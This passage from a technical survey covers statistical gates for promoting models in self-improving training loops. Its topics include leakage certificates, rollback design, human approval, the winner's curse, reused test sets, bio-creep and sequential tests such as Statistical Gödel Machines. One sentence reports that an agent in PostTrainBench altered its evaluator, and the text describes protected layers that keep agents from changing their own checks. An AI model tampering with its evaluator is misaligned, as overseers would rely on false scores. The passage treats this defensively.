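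A limit on the total share of changed decisions wouldn't work, because a useful update is supposed to change some of them. For example, one update applies a new rule for classifying news. News makes up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changes 23.7% of the decisions on it. That alone changes 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit would reject the update even if it changed nothing else.

Leakage is the share of decisions that change outside the region. The developer chooses the maximum leakage to tolerate, ε, such as 5%, and an error rate, α, also often 5%. If the true leakage exceeds ε, the chance that the test ever issues a certificate is at most α. This holds even if the operator checks the result continuously and stops as soon as it looks good.

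After *t* inputs with *S* changed decisions, the test computes the following for each possible leakage rate *p*:

$$M_t(p) = \frac{B(1+S,\;1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}}$$

*B* is the beta function. The numerator is the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible rates, and the denominator is their probability if the rate is *p*. When *p* is the true rate, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If α is 5%, the operator can therefore rule out any rate for which the ratio has reached 20. The operator certifies the update after ruling out every rate above ε. If no decision changes, the formula becomes 1/((*t*+1)(1−*p*)^*t*), and certifying that the rate is at most 2% takes 451 inputs.

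Usama and Qadir tested the protection against repeated checking in simulations, using updates whose leakage was exactly 2%. An ordinary confidence bound, recomputed every five inputs, wrongly certified 33% of these updates, compared with 0.05% for their method.

No ordinary LoRA update on their two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, earned even a 5% certificate. What worked was a change to training that they call anchoring. It adds a penalty when the child's answer probabilities move away from the parent's on unlabeled prompts:

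$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{mean divergence from the parent}$$

With β set to 10, leakage on Qwen fell from 9.9% to 1.4% for a medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the news rule. Anchored medical, legal and news updates on both models received 5% certificates after 200 to 1,750 inputs. The news rule kept almost its full effect, but the medical update's gain on Qwen shrank from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The anchoring prompts have to resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. In one reinforcement learning run, anchoring on multiple-choice questions did little to stop changes in written answers.

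On traffic held out for a final check, 12 of 13 anchored updates received certificates, but for three of those 12, the intended improvement was indistinguishable from zero. A certificate bounds where an update had an effect, so a loop still needs ordinary tests to find out whether the update helped.

The certificates also add up over several promotions, because the total change outside all the declared regions is at most the sum of the separate leakages. After four updates, that total was 19.0% on Qwen with ordinary training and 4.3% with anchoring. But the guarantee weakens with each update, and twenty promotions certified at 5% each guarantee nothing because their bounds sum to 100%. If the loop uses the certificate to decide promotions, it also needs fresh traffic each time or a stricter test, because the next model will depend on the traffic that decided the last promotion.

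A 5% tolerance can also allow damage concentrated in one topic. If legal questions make up 5% of the traffic outside the region, an update could change every legal answer and still meet the limit, so important topics need separate certificates. The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update could meet the requirements for a certificate in that setting.

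### How a rollback works

Before promotion, a rollback only means discarding the child. Withdrawing a model that is already in use takes more preparation. Schröder's system stores each promoted model as a release that no one can overwrite. Its record includes the parent, the datasets, the training settings and the full gate report. Users reach the model through a fixed name, and promotion changes only which release that name points to:

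```
Before rollback:   release 1 → release 2 → release 3

↑

policy:default

After rollback:    release 1 → release 2 → release 3
                                   ↑
                             policy:default
```

When the name is pointed to a different release, the server switches to it without a restart. The rollback command points the name to the release the current one was trained from, and fails if there isn't one. To go back several generations, the operator repeats the command. Another command traces a release back to its source data and forward to everything derived from it. This helps when someone discovers a bad dataset late, because every model descended from it may need to be removed.

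The system moves the name to a child only if the name still points to the release that the child was tested against. Without this condition, two children of release 2 could both pass the gate, and after the first became release 3, the second could replace it despite having been compared only with release 2.

Restoring an earlier model may not be enough to undo a bad update. In Schröder's successful series, every child started from the base model and only the training data carried over. If the operator withdraws a bad model but keeps the examples it wrote or selected, the next child will still train on them, so the operator has to restore the earlier dataset as well.

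Pioneer Agent also trains every version from the base model, so Atreja and colleagues argue that returning to an earlier dataset restores the earlier behaviour. Schröder's retraining results suggest that this is only approximately true, because training on the same data with a different seed can produce a model that gets many previously correct answers wrong. A builder should therefore keep the old weights as well as the old data.

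A rollback can't recover the compute spent on a failed child. In one Pioneer Agent run, the last five of eleven training attempts all scored below the earlier best. A rollback also can't undo answers that people have already used or actions that an agent has already taken, and it can't make the test questions unseen again once their results have influenced the search.

The withdrawn model's answers may also remain in the logs and enter later training data. Atreja and colleagues included this problem in their simulation of naive retraining, in which about 30% of noisy failures received no correction and the model trained on its own wrong answers. If the logs record which release produced each answer, the operator can remove those answers or recheck them.

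A faulty test may also cause a sudden drop in the score. In one Pioneer Agent run, accuracy fell to 11% because the required system prompt was missing from the evaluation. The operator can restore the old model immediately, then score both models again before recording the update as harmful.

### Where people sign off

Most of these systems can promote a model without a person's approval. BCIT promotes models by rule, within limits that people set before the run. Sage-Evolve runs unattended. Its agent can propose changes to its own prompts and tools, but each change must fix logged failures without breaking decisions that previously worked, and the agent can't alter the evaluator or the checks on training data. In Pioneer Agent, a person can overrule the judge's verdict on a logged answer, but Atreja and colleagues describe no approval step for a new model. CLAP records each decision and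 the evidence for it, but doesn't specify who must approve a release.

Among the loops described so far, only EvoTrainer has people confirm every promotion. That may be too slow for a loop that trains many children a day. A builder could let the loop choose its next parent automatically but require a person's approval before any model reaches users. Approval matters more at release because a bad model can cause harm that a rollback can't undo, whereas a mistaken promotion inside the loop mostly wastes compute, as long as the old weights and data remain available. People should also approve any change to the limits, including a request from the agent to lower a target it can't reach.

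## How much evidence a promotion needs

Every promotion rule applies its limits to measured scores, which contain chance error. That error has many chances to cause a wrong promotion, because a loop scores several children, reuses the same questions and repeats the procedure for many rounds. A builder can use basic statistics to estimate how often the loop will promote a child that is no better than its parent, and how many test questions would prevent that.

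### The best of several scores

Suppose a loop trains eight children from one parent, and all eight updates are useless. Parent and children alike would answer 45% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 400 questions, the standard error of each score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Each measured score is the true score plus an error. Since the true scores are equal, the child with the highest score is simply the one with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's average apparent gain is

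$$\text{apparent gain of the best of } K = \kappa_K \, \sigma$$

Here κ is the average value of the largest of *K* standard normal draws. It is 0 for one child, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. The best of the eight useless children therefore appears to gain about 3.5 points.

This calculation assumes that the loop knows the parent's true score. In practice it scores parent and child on the same questions, which reduces the error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out this case for loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. The same statistics apply to trained children. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If *q* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, Δ the true gain and *n* the number of questions, the standard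 error of the measured gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

If a parent model and its updated child differ in correctness on 10% of 400 questions, the measured gain from a useless update has a standard error of 1.6 points. Part of this error comes from chance in the parent's score, which is the same for every child and so doesn't affect which child wins. In Hu and Tang's runs, the part that varied between candidates made up 44% to 60% of the variance. If that share is half, the error is 1.1 points per child, and the best of eight useless children appears to gain 1.6 points on average. That would pass BCIT's requirement of a 0.5-point gain on the target.

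When the children truly differ, only part of the winner's lead is real. On average, that part is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the children's true gains and *e* is the standard deviation of the error that varies between them. This is the breeder's equation again, applied to the score itself. With *s* = 1 point and *e* = 1.1 points, the best of eight children appears 2.1 points better than the average child but is only about 1 point better.

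A loop that keeps a child only when it scores higher than its parent can adopt a worse model even if it tests just one child. If a child is truly 1.6 points worse than its parent, and the standard error of the measured difference is 1.6 points, the child will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear to be 0.8 points better on average.

Dutta and colleagues measured this bias in a side experiment to *Third Eye* with eight parents. Using the same result both to choose a child and to report its gain overstated the gain by 0, 1.25 and 2.09 points for one, two and three candidates. The bias with three candidates is larger than the study's main finding, a drop of 1.78 points after the next update. The main study avoided this bias by using separate questions for selection and scoring.

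The bias can also be smaller than a rough formula suggests. For automated searches for predictive models, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares the best test score found with the test score of the model that separate validation data would have picked. The difference grew with the search budget but reached only 0.27 points, whereas the common approximation σ√(2 ln *K*) gave 1.30. Part of this overestimate arises because the validation data had already picked a good model. The approximation is also too high when there are few candidates, giving 2.04σ instead of 1.42σ for eight. A builder who has saved every candidate's scores can measure the bias directly.

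### Using the same questions again

Scoring the winner on fresh questions removes the bias, but most loops use one development set for the whole run. A child that won partly by luck on those questions then becomes the parent, and its inflated score becomes the one later children must beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It makes further false promotions less likely but may also block real improvements.

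A preregistered study measured how far scores diverge in four settings, with eight random seeds each. After 11 to 20 rounds, the loop's observed score was too high by 13.6 points with 16 selection questions, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. Promotions against an already selected parent overstated their gains by less than the theory for fresh questions predicts. This is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment didn't isolate lock-in as the cause.

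Two remedies from 2015 limit what a searcher can learn from a reused test. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator remembers the best score it has announced so far.
2. It scores each new submission on the hidden questions but compares the result with the best score privately.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, such as 1 point, the evaluator announces it, rounded to the nearest step.
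4. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the searcher learns only that the submission didn't clearly win.

The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, hides small lucky gains from the searcher so that it can't combine them into a large false one. The searcher works freely with an open dataset and sends the evaluator questions, such as how accurate a given model is. The evaluator computes each answer on both the open set and a hidden one. If the two answers nearly agree, it returns the one from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden set's answer with some random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the hidden set is no longer usable. The required size of the hidden set depends mainly on how often the searcher overfits, and only weakly on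 how many questions it asks.

A loop's evaluator could apply either method, with the development questions as the open set, but neither makes a small test sufficient. The Ladder's proven error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions. For 100 submissions and 400 questions, the bound is about 30 points, ignoring constant factors, which is too large to be useful. Hiding small changes should still make the test harder to fit.

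Another option is to write new questions for every round. This is easy when a program can generate the tasks and answers, as in Schröder's experiment with Lua programs, but expensive when experts have to write them. Hu and Tang tried a new selection set each round, in one setting with three seeds, and it did not raise the final gain.

### False promotions over many rounds

Now suppose the loop gives every child a proper test on fresh questions, one that passes a useless update only 5% of the time. If the loop tests 20 useless updates independently, the chance of at least one false promotion is

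$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Keeping an update whenever the score goes up is a much weaker check than a significance test at the 5% level, because a useless update raises the score nearly half the time. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models that edit their own prompts, using 40 development questions. In runs with no large improvement to find, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. Shawn's alternative, a sequential test at the 5% level, accepted almost no edits.

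Hu and Tang give reason to doubt that such losses are typical. They saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones. In the preregistered runs, neither a gate calibrated on pilot data nor a rule that confirms each winner on the other half of the questions beat keep-if-better over whole runs. The gate and the rule may have blocked about as many good changes as bad ones. Both studies changed instructions rather than weights, though, and a later rewrite may fix a bad instruction more easily than further training repairs damaged weights.

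### Permitted losses also add up

A loop can get worse without making any statistical error, because small permitted losses can add up over a chain of promotions, as the earlier example of a 2-point limit showed.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can fall a little with every approval. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied the same process in medical software that updates itself as new data arrive. In their simulations, approval policies without error control regularly made the software gradually less accurate. They also designed policies that compare a modification with earlier approved versions and limit the number of bad approvals over time. These policies still approved most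 useful modifications.

BCIT's experiments may contain an example of small losses adding up. The Reuse-all version, which trained on every past success, lost 2.9 and 3.4 points on the two instruction-following scores, as noted earlier, and ended 1.4 points below the starting model on function calling. Every promotion had passed a gate that permits small losses on skills other than the target. The paper doesn't report how many children Reuse-all promoted or how much each one lost, so this explanation is an inference. The gate could also have missed a larger loss by chance.

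Measuring losses against the starting model limits this slide but doesn't protect later gains. A model that has gained 6 points on SQL could lose all of them and still match the starting model. The reference therefore has to move up once a gain is well established.

### A certificate for each promotion

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Nobody can prove this about a training run. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (first released in October 2025 and since substantially revised), Wu, Yin and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of even one false promotion over a whole run.

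Let *U*(*m*) be the true average score of model *m* on a fixed distribution of questions. At the *k*-th test, the null hypothesis is that the child is no better than its parent:

$$H_k: \; U(\text{child}_k) - U(\text{parent}_k) \le 0$$

The loop may use development data in any way it likes to find a promising child. It then has to freeze the child, the parent, the scoring rule and the test before it draws the confirmation questions. The loop also fixes a total error budget *d*, such as 5%, and gives the *k*-th test the level

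$$\alpha_k = \frac{d}{k(k+1)}$$

With *d* = 5%, the chance of passing a useless child can be at most 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second, 0.42% on the third and 0.045% on the tenth. Failed tests count too, and a restart must not reset the test counter.

The theorem states that the probability of ever making a false promotion is at most *d*. The proof is short. Whatever happened earlier, test *k* promotes a child that is no better with a probability of at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

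$$P(\text{any false promotion}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{d}{k(k+1)} = d\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right) = d$$

In the last sum, each negative term cancels the next positive one, which leaves only 1. The tests need not be independent, so the choice of each child may depend on everything that came before. So, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every promotion in the run is a real improvement in *U*.

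#### The paired binomial test

The theorem works with any test that keeps to its level. For right-or-wrong answers, the simplest is a paired binomial test. The loop counts the questions that only the child gets right, *W*, and those that only the parent gets right, *L*. If the child is no better, each of these questions is at most as likely as a coin toss to favour it. The *p*-value is

$$p = P\left(\text{Binomial}(W+L, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\right)$$

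and the loop promotes the child if *p* ≤ α_k. The loop has to fix the number of questions in advance and run the test once. Adding questions after a disappointing result would break the guarantee.

In Schröder's experiment, the retrained model that beat its original with a *p*-value of 0.008 would pass the first test but not the third. A pass would certify only that model, not the recipe that produced it. Wu and colleagues also insist on this distinction. To certify a recipe, the loop would have to train several pairs of models with new seeds and treat each pair as one observation.

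#### The betting test

A betting test lets the loop look at the results as they come in and stop early. It starts with a wealth of 1. For each question, *X* is 1 if only the child is right, −1 if only the parent is right and 0 otherwise. The loop stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on the child:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

If the child is no better, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At test k, the loop can therefore promote the child as soon as wealth reaches 1/α_k, which is 40 at the first test and 2,200 at the tenth.

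Whether wealth grows, and how fast, depends on the size of the stake. Shawn uses λ = 0.5, so each win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight straight wins reach the threshold of 20 for a 5% test, but long-run growth requires the child to win more than 63% of the questions on which the models differ. Suppose a child gains 2 points and the models differ on 10% of questions, with the child winning 6% and losing 4%. It then wins only 60% of the differing questions, so its wealth tends to shrink however many questions the loop adds. With a stake of 0.2, it would reach the first threshold after about 1,800 questions on average. Because the gain isn't known beforehand, Wu and colleagues split the initial wealth among several stakes fixed in advance and add up the results.

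### What happened in the experiments

Wu and colleagues began with a problem small enough that they could know the true gain from every update. The task was to solve 36 numerical integration problems within an error tolerance, and each update changed how finely the configuration divided the interval. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances. They screened each candidate on eight sampled problems. For candidates that passed, the confirming rules then used up to 1,024 further samples.

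| Rule | Runs with a false promotion | Problems solved at the end | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser tolerance** | | | |
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shrinking levels, 5% in total | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| **Stricter tolerance** | | | |
| Screening alone | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
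| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| Shrinking levels, 5% in total | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

Under the looser tolerance, screening alone made a false promotion in three quarters of the runs, and each of those runs included an update that did real harm. The final result was still less than 2 points worse than with confirmation, which took about nine times as many comparisons. Later updates had evidently repaired most of the damage. Under the stricter tolerance, confirmation required more comparisons and brought no benefit. The shrinking levels had no advantage over a separate 5% test under either tolerance.

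A second set of simulations used invented updates, some useful, some neutral and some harmful, in four settings. The shrinking levels lowered the share of runs with a false promotion from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the false promotions they prevented were of neutral updates. Separate 5% tests promoted a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000 in each setting, so the shrinking levels could prevent very few harmful promotions.

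The stricter levels also blocked useful updates, and total improvement was lower in all four settings. In one setting where useful updates were small, the loop with shrinking levels promoted an average of 0.32 useful updates per run instead of 1.30, and its total gain was about a quarter as large. This was partly because the stake didn't suit small gains. At the tenth attempt, Wu and colleagues' test succeeded 4.6% of the time for an update of that size, but they calculated that no valid test with 512 observations could succeed more than 14.6% of the time.

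The third experiment used a real model, a small image classifier called ResNet-18, trained on 100 categories from ImageNet. In each round, the loop trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on development images. It then compared that copy with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 other images.

| Test | Level | Gain on development images | Only child right / only parent right | Gain on confirmation | Decision |
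|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | +11.69 pp | 3,941 / 954 | +11.95 pp | promote |
| 2 | 0.83% | +0.43 pp | 401 / 405 | −0.02 pp | keep parent |

On 12,804 further images, the promoted model scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%. The rejected child scored 77.39%, so the loop lost almost nothing by rejecting it. Both decisions were easy, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same ones. Two tests are too few to show whether the error guarantee holds over a long run. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several improvements from earlier training experiments as certified, because their reported statistical bounds didn't support promotion.

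The loop drew both confirmation samples from the same pool. This is valid if it draws a new random sample after freezing each child, even though some images come up twice. The certificate then applies only to accuracy on that pool. If the loop learns from repeated results on the pool, its accuracy there can rise without any gain on images outside it.

### The price in test questions

Suppose a child is truly 2 points better than its parent, and the builder wants an 80% chance of promoting it. The simplest formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1:

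$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2$$

Here μ is the true gain and β is the accepted chance of missing it. With μ = 0.02, β = 0.2 and the first level of 2.5%, the bracket squared is about 10.2, and multiplying it by 5,000 gives roughly 51,000 questions.

The paired binomial test needs far fewer questions because it takes into account that the two models usually agree. If they differ on 10% of questions, it needs about 2,000. That share is realistic, since the parent and child in Schröder's comparison differed on 57 of 889 questions, or 6.4%. The table gives approximate numbers for a total error budget of 5%, assuming the models differ on 10% of questions.

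| True gain | Hoeffding, 1st test | Hoeffding, 10th test | Paired test, 1st | Paired test, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 51,000 | 82,000 | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| 1 pp | 203,000 | 327,000 | 8,000 | 17,500 |
| 0.5 pp | 814,000 | 1,308,000 | 32,000 | 70,000 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed, while going from the first test to the tenth only about doubles it. If the builder knows that a run will include at most ten tests, it is simpler to use a significance level of 0.5% for every test. Each test for a 2-point gain then takes about 3,000 questions.

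Few benchmarks are this large. BIRD, the SQL benchmark in Li and colleagues' runs, has only 400 questions. If parent and child differ on 40 of them, the child has to win at least 27 to pass the first test, a measured gain of 3.5 points. At the tenth test it has to win 31, a gain of 5.5 points. A child with a true gain of 2 points would pass the first test about one time in five.

If a loop keeps the number of questions fixed while the levels shrink, promotions become harder and harder. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the evidence in each test, such a loop makes only finitely many promotions, even if it runs forever. Feng, Emerson and Simon had already described this loss of power for medical software. A builder can delay the loss by first screening children on development data, which uses none of the error budget, and testing only those that look clearly better.

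### What a certificate does not cover

The guarantee concerns one number, *U*. A certificate for SQL accuracy doesn't cover refusals or honesty, so the loop needs separate evidence that the other losses stay within their limits. This takes about as many questions as showing a gain. If a child has lost nothing, showing that it is less than 2 points worse takes another 2,000 questions, under the same assumptions as before. IFEval has only 541 prompts. If the models differ on 10% of them, a child that is truly 3 points worse will still appear to meet a 2-point limit almost one time in four.

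Requiring several tests to pass doesn't increase the chance of a false promotion, so each test can use the full level for that attempt. But it also makes good children fail more often. If a good child passes each of two independent tests 80% of the time, it will pass both only 64% of the time.

The promise of steady improvement also holds only if *U* stays the same. If the loop switches benchmarks, changes the weights in an average or starts serving different users, earlier certificates apply only to the old objective. A model can then pass every test and still end up worse on either objective than it was at some earlier point.

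Finally, the test assumes that the scores have not been tampered with. If an agent alters the evaluator, as happened in PostTrainBench, the certificate will be statistically correct but based on the wrong scores. Wu and colleagues therefore require a protected layer, which no update can change, for the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code and the record of the remaining error budget.

### Two related designs

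*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the first version of *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Its system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and edits the software around it. SEA's gate computes a lower bound on the gain from an edit, then subtracts a correction for the edit's effect on the agent's future data. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. This permits small losses, which could add up over a run of accepted edits (bio-creep). The error levels follow a different schedule, proportional to 1/(*k* ln²(*k*+1)), which allots about 61% of the error budget to the first test. Sengupta states that the separate statistical methods are sound but does not prove that their combination is safe.

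The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. On 52 software repair tasks, a run with only the gate switched on solved 36, compared with 29 for a control run without any of the system's algorithms. But the gate had accepted no edits, so both runs used the same configuration and the seven-task difference was chance. The full system solved 34, and Sengupta credits its algorithms with the five-task lead over the control, but that lead is smaller than the difference between the two identical configurations. The full system also ran without the gate, because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while everything else together took seven minutes.

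Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also keep the model fixed. Their main rule, Two-Gate validation, treats tasks that the current agent fails separately from those it solves. An edit's gain on the failed tasks must cover the largest permitted change on the solved ones, plus the measurement error. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the rule permits an average change of 5 points on the other 60%. Those changes could lower the overall score by 3 points, so the edit's gain on the failed tasks must add more than 3 points to that score. As in Wu and colleagues' theorem, adding the error probabilities of the separate steps gives an upper limit on the probability of error for the whole run.

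This rule becomes too strict as an agent improves, because the agent has fewer failures left to fix, and those fixes must offset the loss the rule assumes. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that instead subtracts the loss measured for each edit. They also prove that as the agent's score approaches perfect, the evidence any reliable test needs in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

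Their experiment shows how many good updates a cautious gate can miss. They generated 288 edits to a data-science programming agent and tested each on 48 validation tasks, and only two passed. On separate tasks, with three new runs per agent and task, 26% to 39% of the edits from each generation method appeared to meet the target. Further analysis of one rejected edit found a gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks. The target was loose, since it allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks the agent had solved. By the paper's theorem, meeting it guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The edits that met the target were therefore not all safe to adopt, but 48 tasks were clearly too few to identify the good ones.

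### Where to spend the evidence

Most loops can't produce a certificate for every promotion, and the experiments give little reason to require one. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the stricter levels mostly prevented harmless errors, and Hu and Tang's stricter rules did not improve the final result. A builder could instead let the loop promote children during the search by a rule that requires less testing, and at long intervals test the latest child against the last model that passed a full test. If the child fails, the loop returns to that model.

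This plan needs few tests, so the error level allowed for each one stays high. It also limits bio-creep, because losses from several promotions all count in a single comparison. The combined gain from several promotions is also easier to detect than the small gain from each. If the latest child is truly 5 points better than the last certified model and they differ on 15% of questions, a first test with 80% power needs about 500 questions. Those questions must not have influenced any of the promotions in between.

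Smaller samples can still correct the gains a loop reports. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gains, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A sample of that size is enough to show whether a group of loops tends to report inflated gains, but too small to decide whether to promote one child.
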